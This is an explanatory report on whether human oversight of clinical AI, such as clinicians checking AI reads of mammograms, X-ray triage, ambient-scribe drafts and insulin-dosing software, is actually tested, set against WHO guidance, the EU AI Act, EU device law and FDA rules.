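# Whether Clinical AI Is Tested for Human Oversight and Accountability

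## What human oversight and accountability mean in clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, including the language models behind chatbots, to inform or carry out a task in patient care. Hospitals use it to find suspicious areas on scans, rank patients by urgency and write up consultations. The software makes mistakes, some of them dangerous, so health regulators generally expect a qualified person to stay in charge. Human oversight means that this person monitors the AI in use and has the ability and authority to disregard its output, correct it or stop the system. Accountability concerns whether anyone can trace, explain and put right an error after it happens, and whose job that is. The World Health Organization, the US Food and Drug Administration and the EU's AI Act all set out expectations of this kind, in different terms.

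### Three working arrangements

What humans oversee depends on how the clinician and the software divide the work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) groups these arrangements into three broad modes. AI can assist a clinician or act as a second reader, it can sort cases, or it can draft something that a clinician checks and signs.

In breast screening in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two people normally read every mammogram. If they disagree, other readers arbitrate and decide whether to call the woman back. Some centres also arbitrate every proposed recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres to test a Google AI tool in place of the second reader. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated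 the resulting cases. The new arrangement detected cancer no worse than two humans, within the margin the researchers had set, and halved the number of initial human readings. Arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other, so part of the clinicians' work moved from reading mammograms to resolving disagreements between a colleague and the AI tool.

AI can also influence clinicians less visibly, by sorting cases and so changing what they look at first. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a trial at five NHS trusts in which an AI tool moved suspicious chest X-rays up the queue so that radiology staff would report on them sooner. The error to guard against is the tool classing a worrying X-ray as normal, because that X-ray is not moved up the queue.

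The drafting arrangement has spread through ambient scribes, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a draft note. Clinicians composed notes aloud with older dictation software, but *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that with a scribe they review the text instead. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for two months and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained something that nobody had discussed. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could do serious harm if left uncorrected. One of these told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which had never been the plan.

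Other researchers have found more errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of drafts had at least one error. Different products and different definitions of an error may explain much of the gap. But the Davis physicians were grading drafts of their own consultations, so the count leaves out any errors they missed.

### Assistance and oversight

In each of these examples a person and an AI system share a task, but that alone does not amount to oversight. If a radiologist finds a tumour because the software pointed to it, the software has assisted the radiologist by improving their decision. Oversight requires the radiologist to protect the patient from the software's failures.

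*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed. It defines the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also separates a task layer from an oversight layer. For example, if software searches head scans for fresh bleeding, a radiologist in the task layer uses the regions it highlights to reach a diagnosis. In the oversight layer, the same radiologist may correct a false result on the spot, a senior colleague may audit diagnoses, and a safety officer may monitor whether the tool's accuracy declines over the months.

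The two layers are roles, and one person can hold both. This makes oversight hard to observe from outside, because a correct report looks the same whether the software helped the radiologist or the radiologist caught the software's mistake. A study can therefore show that radiologists find more bleeds with AI without showing how they handle the scans the AI gets wrong.

Gaube and colleagues also set out what an overseer needs. Monitoring requires access to the relevant information and the ability to notice a warning sign and read it correctly. Intervening requires authority, skill and an action that is still feasible in the time available. Doctors using an ambient scribe can easily lack the information they need. A draft can be checked only against the conversation itself, and the Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A doctor reviewing a draft that late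 works from memory unless the product keeps a transcript. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* includes whether users can review the transcript among its questions for buyers.

### Override, automation bias and calibrated reliance

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow an AI output. It is appropriate if the output was wrong and wrongful if the output was right. In the breast-screening study, arbitration removed many false alarms, as intended, but the arbitrators also overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman who had cancer or whose cancer emerged later.

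Even these 93 cases are not all clearly wrongful overrides. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and for 36 of those the AI had not marked the right place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot and dismissed the flag judged that spot sensibly but missed the patient's cancer. Whether that is a wrongful override depends on whether the AI's output meant "recall this woman" or "look here", which a study has to decide before it starts counting.

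Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026), people over-rely on automated outputs when a system looks technically advanced, when their institution has endorsed it, or when they are short of time. Many hospital tools are used under all three conditions. Woznitza and colleagues describe the opposite failure, a "cry wolf" effect in which repeated false flags lead the reader to stop trusting the AI, even when it is right.

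Ideally, clinicians show calibrated reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a tool reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A clinician who accepts every reading ends with 90 correct results and catches no errors. A more sceptical clinician corrects 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly changes 9 of the 90 correct readings, and ends with 89. The first clinician has slightly higher overall accuracy, although only the second exercised any oversight. Which of them is better for patients depends on how much harm the different mistakes would have caused.

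*Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that close agreement between a model's risk scores and its users' actions may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words loosely. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a literature review, found authors using "responsibility" interchangeably with the other two. The words mean different things, and in a hospital what they describe can fall on different parties.

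Responsibility here concerns whose task something is. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call this role-responsibility and distinguish it from having caused an event, being legally liable for it and being morally to blame. On their account, an AI system can have tasks but not legal or moral duties, so those duties stay with people and institutions. They propose that a role is reasonable to give somebody when it is clearly stated, suits its context, does not conflict with the person's other duties and can be carried out with the support available. Their example of failing the last test is a self-driving car whose designers expect the driver to take over instantly. A clinician expected to catch errors that nobody could reliably spot in the time allowed is in much the same position.

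Accountability is about who must explain what happened and put it right. Liability is about who pays, or suffers some other penalty, in law.

Suppose a physician signs the draft note with the unwanted aspirin and the patient has a bleed. The physician was responsible for checking the note, and the hospital was responsible for training the staff and monitoring the product. Accountability means that somebody can reconstruct how the instruction got into the record, tell the patient, and correct both the record and whatever let the error through. That requires the draft, the edits and perhaps the recording to have been kept. Courts and insurers then deal with liability, and the physician's signature may not settle it. NHS England warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims arising from the use of AI products, and advises them to set out suppliers' responsibilities by contract.

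### How researchers test clinical AI

Evidence about clinical AI comes from several kinds of study, which differ in how closely they resemble real care.

The benchmark is the least realistic test. Researchers score the software alone on a fixed set of questions or images with known answers. A retrospective test uses the records of past patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography tool on 115,973 old mammograms, with the results checked against 39 months of follow-up. The tool's sensitivity, the share of cancers it caught, was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because the count included cancers found only after the screening visit.

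In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same set of cases with and without AI. *ESR Essentials* describes one in which AI raised sensitivity on mammograms from 83% to 86% and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) from 77% to 79%. The setting is still artificial, which seems to affect the results. The same guidance cites a systematic review in which AI working alone beat human readers in reader studies but only matched them approximately when compared with radiologists' original decisions in routine screening.

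In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients while clinicians cannot see its output. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran one for six months with a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions, for which the hospital stored every prediction. Silent trials can expose problems that tests on old data miss. When Google's mammography tool processed live cases at 12 sites without affecting care, the new data differed enough from the old that its threshold for flagging a case needed resetting. Practice varies, and a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance for silent evaluation.

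Studies in which the AI can affect care come next. In a prospective study, clinicians use the tool with current patients while researchers record what happens, as at Davis. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the AI at random, so any difference in results is likely to come from the tool. LungIMPACT randomised by day, so the AI reordered the X-ray queue on some days and not on others.

Every trial also needs an endpoint, the result its researchers choose in advance to judge success. LungIMPACT had two, the time from chest X-ray to a CT scan and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis. Across 93,326 X-rays, AI sorting cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34.1. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without AI sorting, and the time to diagnosis did not differ significantly (44 days with sorting, 46 without). The tool would have counted as a success on the same data if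 the researchers had chosen reporting time as the endpoint.

A more realistic study does not necessarily provide more information about oversight. In a benchmark, a retrospective test of the software alone or a silent trial, no clinician acts on the output, so nobody can override it. A reader study is far less realistic than a silent trial, but it can test oversight directly if it includes wrong outputs and the researchers record how clinicians respond to them. Even a large randomised trial may not measure oversight.

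### A procedure and its effect

NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve an AI scribe's output before anything further is done with it. A hospital can have this oversight procedure in place for years without knowing its effect, such as the share of dangerous errors that the review removes.

The Davis pilot comes close to showing how many potentially serious errors survived into signed notes, but it doesn't report that figure. Taylor and colleagues measured how often drafts contained such an error, and the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians left 143 of these notes (14.9%) unedited. An unedited note may have needed no changes, or the physician may not have read it properly.

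Much writing on the subject does not address this gap. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe arrangements in which clinicians "validate, refine, or override" the software's recommendations, and say these arrangements lead to fewer medical errors and safer care than either AI or clinicians alone. Their paper is a narrative review without pooled results, which is weak support for so broad a claim. Gaube and colleagues argue that the mere presence of overseers does not guarantee any reduction in risk and may create an illusion of control. Madeira and colleagues make a similar point about psychiatry, where a clinician can remain formally responsible for a decision while deferring to the machine in practice.

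Regulators count on human oversight as a safeguard for patients. Has anyone tested whether it is one?

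## What WHO guidance and the EU AI Act require

World Health Organization (WHO) guidance is not legally binding. The EU's AI Act is law and places duties on the companies that develop clinical AI and the hospitals that use it, but the duties most relevant to testing human oversight do not apply yet.

### WHO's advice

WHO wrote *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) for governments, developers and health services. Its first principle is human autonomy, meaning that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. To ensure responsibility, WHO proposes a "human warranty", in which clinicians and patients help evaluate a technology during its development and use, and people supervise it at chosen points before and after the algorithm runs. WHO advises where to place the supervisors but gives no measure of how many errors they should catch.

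WHO came closer to asking for evidence in *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023). It suggests that regulators match the clinical evidence they expect to a tool's risk, with randomised trials for the riskiest tools and closer monitoring after release. But this evidence concerns clinical performance, not human oversight. The LungIMPACT trial of X-ray sorting, which measured waiting times, would meet such a request.

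In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. Strong and colleagues highlight its emphasis on managing risk throughout a model's life, transparency, and involving qualified professionals in deployment and use. WHO also recommends that governments require independent audits of models in large-scale use, and that the results be public. Auditors could measure how often clinicians catch a model's mistakes, but the recommendation doesn't single out human oversight.

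### When a medical device is "high-risk"

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale.

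Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on the safety of medical devices. The MDR sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can generally assess Class I devices themselves, but a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess devices in the higher classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in Class IIa or above, so most diagnostic AI will be high-risk under the AI Act.

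In 2026, EU lawmakers narrowed the Act's contested definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. The classification of diagnostic software sold on its own doesn't depend on that definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as a product in its own right if the provider markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a law listed in the Act regulates it directly. The draft's worked examples cover lifts, trains, toys and farm machinery, but not medicine.

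An ambient scribe may not count as a medical device if it only writes up consultations and its maker claims no medical purpose for it. In that case, it would not qualify as high-risk through the medical-device route. The errors in the Davis drafts showed that a tool can be dangerous without being high-risk in the Act's sense.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 sets out the human oversight requirement. It applies to the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs.

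The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The word "effectively" is the strongest basis for requesting evidence, because people could hardly oversee a system effectively if nobody could spot its errors. However, the Act does not define the word, and the duty concerns what the design makes possible, so a provider could meet it with a well-designed product that a hospital then oversees badly.

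Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is close to Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight. It also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could arguably include a hurried doctor signing drafts unread. But the paragraph requires only that oversight "aim to" reduce risk, which is easier to document than an actual reduction.

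The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the software to hide its output until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, or specify that the hospital should have a second radiologist settle disagreements.

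The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

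The item on automation bias is the most striking, since few laws name a psychological tendency. It requires awareness of the bias, so a provider might satisfy it with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course. Whether clinicians who know about the bias are any less prone to it is an empirical question.

Article 14 protects the power to override an AI system, and the arbitrators in the London breast-screening study were using that power even when they dismissed correct warnings of cancer. A provider can show that the power exists by demonstrating an override button, but testing whether clinicians use it well requires a study in which the right answers are known.

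The fifth paragraph is the only one to specify how many people must check an output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, but not cancer diagnosis. It generally bars acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That list resembles the conditions Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight, and "support" could reasonably include enough time to check. Hospitals remain free to organise their staff and resources.

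The Act has no test of competence. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the Act's separate rule on general AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stricter duty towards the people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

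Hospitals must also monitor the system on the basis of its instructions. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. A hospital that never counts the AI errors its clinicians miss may not find a reason to suspend the system.

Record-keeping is the most useful duty for accountability. Hospitals must keep the system's logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short in cancer care, where the test of Google's mammography tool on old scans relied on 39 months of follow-up. A hospital that kept logs for only the minimum period could lose them before anyone discovered an error. The logs may also omit the clinician's reasons, because software can record that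 someone changed its output but not why, unless it prompts the user for a reason.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when AI is involved in decisions about them, but only for systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. An ordinary diagnostic device is high-risk under Annex I instead, so Article 26 doesn't require deployers to tell patients about it.

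In an EU study, only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for the EU AI Act's obligations (cited in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*).

### Does any article require a test?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires measuring whether oversight works. Other provisions might, and the five that come closest concern providers (Council of the EU, 2024).

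| Provision | What the provider must do | How it could bear on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | If the provider relies on clinicians to catch errors, the remaining risk depends on how many they catch |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Document the testing and assess which oversight measures the system needs | The file must cover the measures, though not expressly their success rate |
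| Article 13, instructions for use | Describe the oversight measures to the deployer | A hospital learns what to do, and perhaps not how well it works |
| Article 15, accuracy | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the metrics | The figure describes the software alone, without the clinician's corrections |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Collect data on performance in use and check that the system still complies | The data could include overrides and missed errors |

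The best argument for a test of oversight is in Article 9. Testing has to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, and these include Article 14, on human oversight. The provider also needs such a test to estimate risk. Suppose a tool produces 20 dangerously wrong outputs in every 1,000, and the provider's risk file lists the clinician's review as the safeguard. Two of those errors reach patients if clinicians catch 90% of them, but fourteen do if clinicians catch only 30%. Unless the provider has measured how many errors clinicians catch, it cannot know which of these risks it has declared acceptable.

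This reading is persuasive but far from the only one possible, because the provider chooses the metrics. A provider could test whether users understand the instructions, whether they can find the override button and whether the system stops when told to, and then conclude that people can oversee the system effectively. These tests are worthwhile, but a product could pass them all while its users missed most of its errors. No authority has had to choose between the two readings in enforcement, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

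Technical standards would normally settle such a question. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standards for high-risk AI are late, however, and the European Union gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the duties.

Official guidance has not yet filled the gap. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. It has until 1 August 2027 to explain how providers can combine the Act's risk and quality management with what product laws already require. Guidance on post-market monitoring, with an optional template, is due by 2 September 2027. The original Act provided for a binding template, which could have required every provider to report the same oversight outcomes, but lawmakers chose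 flexibility.

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national device regulators, helped produce a set of questions and answers for medical devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the group recommends designing AI around its users and addresses how manufacturers should document usability work. Eight months later, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, still found guidance on oversight limited. They called for minimum oversight actions, thresholds for passing a case to a specialist and a clear division of work between manufacturer and hospital. Without a shared threshold, two notified bodies could demand quite different evidence for the same product.

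### What device law already requires

The MDR currently governs clinical AI sold as a device in the EU. Shojaei and colleagues compared its post-market duties with those of the AI Act and sorted them into ten groups. Human oversight was one of two groups covered much more by the AI Act than by the MDR. The closest MDR provision they found was a general requirement on software safety, which could imply some means of override but does not assign anyone to oversight.

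The MDR requires more of manufacturers in other respects. They must carry out a clinical evaluation, a continuing assessment of whether the evidence supports the device's safety and performance. They must also reduce the risk of use errors, taking account of users' training and working conditions. Usability testing is therefore probably the closest thing in current EU law to a test of oversight. A manufacturer could show radiologists realistic cases with wrong AI outputs and count how many they correct. But it could also use only correct outputs, and the test would then show only whether people can operate the interface. Clinical evaluation has a similar limitation, because evidence that radiologists find more cancers with a device need not cover how they handle its errors.

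The MDR would reveal more about failing oversight than the AI Act in one respect, because it requires manufacturers to look for and report significant increases in non-serious incidents. Shojaei and colleagues found no equivalent duty in the Act. Their examples for a prostate scanning tool include a growing number of obvious, advanced cancers that the software marks with low confidence, and highlighted regions that drift away from the tumour even though the overall classification is right. A radiologist who corrects such problems prevents immediate harm, but the manufacturer may never see the trend unless somebody records the corrections.

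### Both laws applied to a prostate MRI tool

Shojaei and colleagues base their whole comparison on that prostate tool, a plausible product modelled on an AI system developed for PI-CAI, an international benchmarking challenge. They analyse what each law would require if a hospital used the tool, and they include no clinical data.

The software analyses a patient's MRI scans and clinical information for cancer serious enough to need attention. If it is highly confident that there is no such cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Less certain negatives and likely cancers go to a radiologist. This is meant to save specialists' time, and the researchers cite a study in which this kind of triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

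The tool is in Class III, the highest class, under the MDR and is high-risk under the AI Act. Both laws therefore apply in full, and Article 14's requirement for human oversight conflicts with the tool's purpose. The patients most exposed to an undetected error are those the software clears, and no radiologist looks at their scans. Someone can override those results, but nothing in particular prompts them to do so.

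Shojaei and colleagues point out that "oversight" could mean verifying each output or ensuring that the whole system works properly. Under the first meaning, a radiologist has to read every scan and the tool saves little work. They prefer the second, provided the tool rules out cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists do and uncertain cases still go to a person. They also doubt that hospitals can rely on clinicians' vigilance, which declines under routine use and pressure to work faster. Their preference fits Article 14's requirement of proportionate measures, although the article could also be read more strictly, as requiring more checking when a tool has greater autonomy.

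Under their proposal, scanner operators would flag poor images, and users would send a case to a radiologist if the AI output looked inconsistent with the scan. Radiologists would reread a random sample of the cleared cases, and urologists and pathologists would report any serious cancer they found that the tool had ruled out. The hospital's imaging system would record the AI output and any override, with a brief reason for the override.

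The protection the sample gives depends on its size, which neither law specifies. Suppose the tool clears 1,000 men in a year and wrongly clears 10 of them. If radiologists reread 5% of the cleared scans, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the 10, so the hospital could follow its procedure and find no errors in most years. Rereading 30% would almost certainly catch at least one of the errors, provided that the radiologists recognised it, but would take much of the time the tool was meant to save. The follow-up from urology and pathology may therefore matter more than the sample, though it arrives later.

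The two laws are more definite about accountability. The researchers treat any missed or delayed diagnosis of serious prostate cancer as an incident. If several cleared patients turn out to have cancer, the hospital should report the cluster as a suspected serious incident and preserve the scans and AI outputs. The manufacturer must investigate, and both laws set a reporting deadline of 10 days after a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The manufacturer must keep its technical documentation for ten years. The hospital must keep its logs, which show what happened to a particular patient, for at least six months.

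### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. In June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues were still advising hospitals to prepare for the August 2026 date. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Medical devices belong to the second group, so Articles 14 and 26 apply to them from 2 August 2028. A tool for triaging emergency patients may also fall under Annex III, in which case the earlier date might apply.

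If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The Omnibus explains that this exemption covers the model, not just the individual copies already sold. A company could therefore launch a diagnostic tool in July 2028 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14, and hospitals using it would have no Article 26 duties for it either. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter a good deal to public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

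The content of the duties may change before they start. The Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements can be limited. These rules can limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The MDR has no specific oversight duty, so it would be hard to argue that it already provides the equivalent of Article 14.

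In December 2025 the Commission separately proposed changes to the MDR that could go much further, because they would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, also mentions continuing efforts to keep devices from falling under several frameworks at once in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

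The Omnibus itself left medical devices in Section A but moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must now write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into machinery law by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over do not include Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to design for oversight, but hospitals could lose the explicit duty to assign oversight to someone with the competence, authority and support to do it.

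## What the FDA requires

US device law has no general provision on human oversight like Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use. Congress has excluded some software from device regulation, partly because a clinician can check its recommendations. For software that remains a device, the FDA recommends that manufacturers study how people use it. In August 2026, the agency also published ideas for regulating generative AI, under which it would assign a product a lower risk if a clinician supervised it.

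### Decision support that is not a device

The exclusion dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) contains the agency's current interpretation of it. Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and Haynes Boone, in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, two law firms, summarise the four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

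- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It is intended to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

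The first criterion rules out most of the tools described so far. Software that reads mammograms, chest X-rays or prostate scans is still a device, even if a radiologist could easily check its results. The exclusion matters more for software that works from text and records, such as a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic. It covers only advice to professionals, so an app that advises patients directly does not qualify.

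The fourth criterion concerns oversight. The FDA revised its interpretation of it on 6 January 2026, replacing guidance from 2022, and issued the present version on 29 January. The main change is to how the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions, which the 2022 guidance considered to fail the third criterion. Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), explains that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, because it thinks clinicians may not be able to review such software's reasoning independently. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

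Both considerations make sense as predictions about how people behave. A doctor with thirty seconds to decide will probably not read an explanation. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so developers have to guess where the boundary lies. Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, quotes one of the few clear examples, in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device.

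The statute doesn't require anyone to test whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. It concerns what the software is intended to enable, and a developer can support a claim about intention with the product's design and labelling. If the developer concludes that its software meets all four criteria, the product is not a device and needs no FDA clearance. The agency therefore receives no application with evidence to examine, though it can object later if it disagrees.

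Suppose the antibiotic program shows the guideline it followed and the kidney test it used to set the dose. A doctor can review both, so the program may well satisfy the fourth criterion. But if the kidney test is three months old and the patient has since become much sicker, the doctor has to notice the date and see why it matters, even though the information needed to catch the mistake is on the screen. A developer could study how often doctors catch such mistakes by giving them a set of recommendations that includes some based on outdated results, but the Cures Act allows it to sell the program without doing this study.

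Congress excluded this software from regulation partly because clinicians would apply their own judgement, but the exclusion also removed a regulator's usual opportunity to check how well that judgement works.

### What manufacturers of AI devices must show

Software that still counts as a device usually reaches the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Some rules about the manufacturer's evidence are binding, but most of what the FDA has written about people and AI working together is advice.

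The best-known advice is "Principle 7", which secondary sources attribute to various documents. It comes from *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a list of ten guiding principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published jointly in October 2021. Under this principle, developers of a model with a human in the loop should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own version of the principles in January 2025, so a reference to the "international" principle may mean that version.

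Principle 7 is the closest US policy comes to a general request for testing clinicians and software together. It is not binding, and a team can score well even if the clinician catches no errors.

In January 2025 the FDA also issued a long draft guidance for developers of AI devices, titled "Artificial Intelligence Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations" (Citeline, *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*). The agency publishes drafts for comment, and finalising one does not make it law. The FDA states in the draft that its guidance documents generally create no legally enforceable responsibilities, and that "should" means something is recommended but not required.

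In its 2016 guidance on human-factors testing, the FDA recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, meaning those where a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and watch representative users attempt them under realistic conditions with the finished design. Checking an AI output could count as a critical task, in which case the tests could include wrong outputs. Usability testing under EU device law could include them too.

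Human-factors studies are usually large enough to expose a confusing screen, which is their purpose, but they can give only a rough estimate of how often users catch an AI error. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If clinicians in general missed a particular error 18% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 15 participants caught it.

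Some FDA requirements are legally binding. The Quality Management System Regulation, in force since February 2026, requires manufacturers to validate that a finished design suits its intended use. The agency also sets special controls, which have the force of regulation, for particular types of device. Under one of these, manufacturers of software that helps radiologists diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer must provide test results showing that it improves the radiologists' performance. This means testing radiologists and software together, but the rule covers only certain products and does not specifically require testing on cases the software gets wrong.

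### UpDoc, a language model under supervision

UpDoc, prescription software that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions about their insulin, is an example of a supervised language-model product that has passed through this system. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The clearance letter (FDA, 2025) places UpDoc in Class II, the middle risk class, under the regulation the agency uses for drug-dose calculators, which is named after predictive lung-function calculators. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared software to use language models that deal directly with patients.

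A clinician specifies a treatment plan, and the software collects information from the patient in conversation. A deterministic algorithm, rather than the language model, then calculates the next insulin dose within the clinician's parameters, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, found in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that the public FDA record is much narrower than the device maker's launch language about a broad clinical AI platform.

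This design removes a serious hazard, because a language model cannot output a dose outside the rules. It also changes supervision, because the clinician exercises control mostly in advance, by choosing the plan and its limits. The errors that matter are therefore those within the limits.

For example, suppose the plan adds two units of insulin when a patient's morning glucose is above 130. The patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150. The algorithm then follows its rule and adds two units, an increase the clinician has already authorised. If this happens several mornings in a row, the patient's blood sugar could fall dangerously low. A reading sent straight from the glucose meter would prevent this mistake, and the record summarised by Innolitics lists a Bluetooth connection for that purpose. Only the patient can report other information, such as whether they felt faint or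 skipped a meal.

Whether supervision catches such errors depends on what the clinician sees afterwards, how soon they see it, and whether anything prompts a closer look. A test could give clinicians a month of simulated patient records, some containing misheard readings or badly chosen limits, and measure how many of these errors they found before the patient would have been harmed.

Under the 510(k) process, the FDA had little reason to require a test of clinician oversight. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator that also worked from a clinician's instructions and the patient's glucose data. The company's summary says the two products have the same intended use. Clinicians already supervised d-Nav, so the comparison assumed supervision. The record also lists compliance with human-factors standards, but a manufacturer can meet these without measuring how many dosing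 errors a supervising clinician catches.

Evidence from outside the application also needs careful interpretation. Digital Health Insights reports that a clinical trial discussed in connection with UpDoc's product ended three months before the founders set up the company. The trial's results may be relevant to the approach, but they predate the version the FDA cleared.

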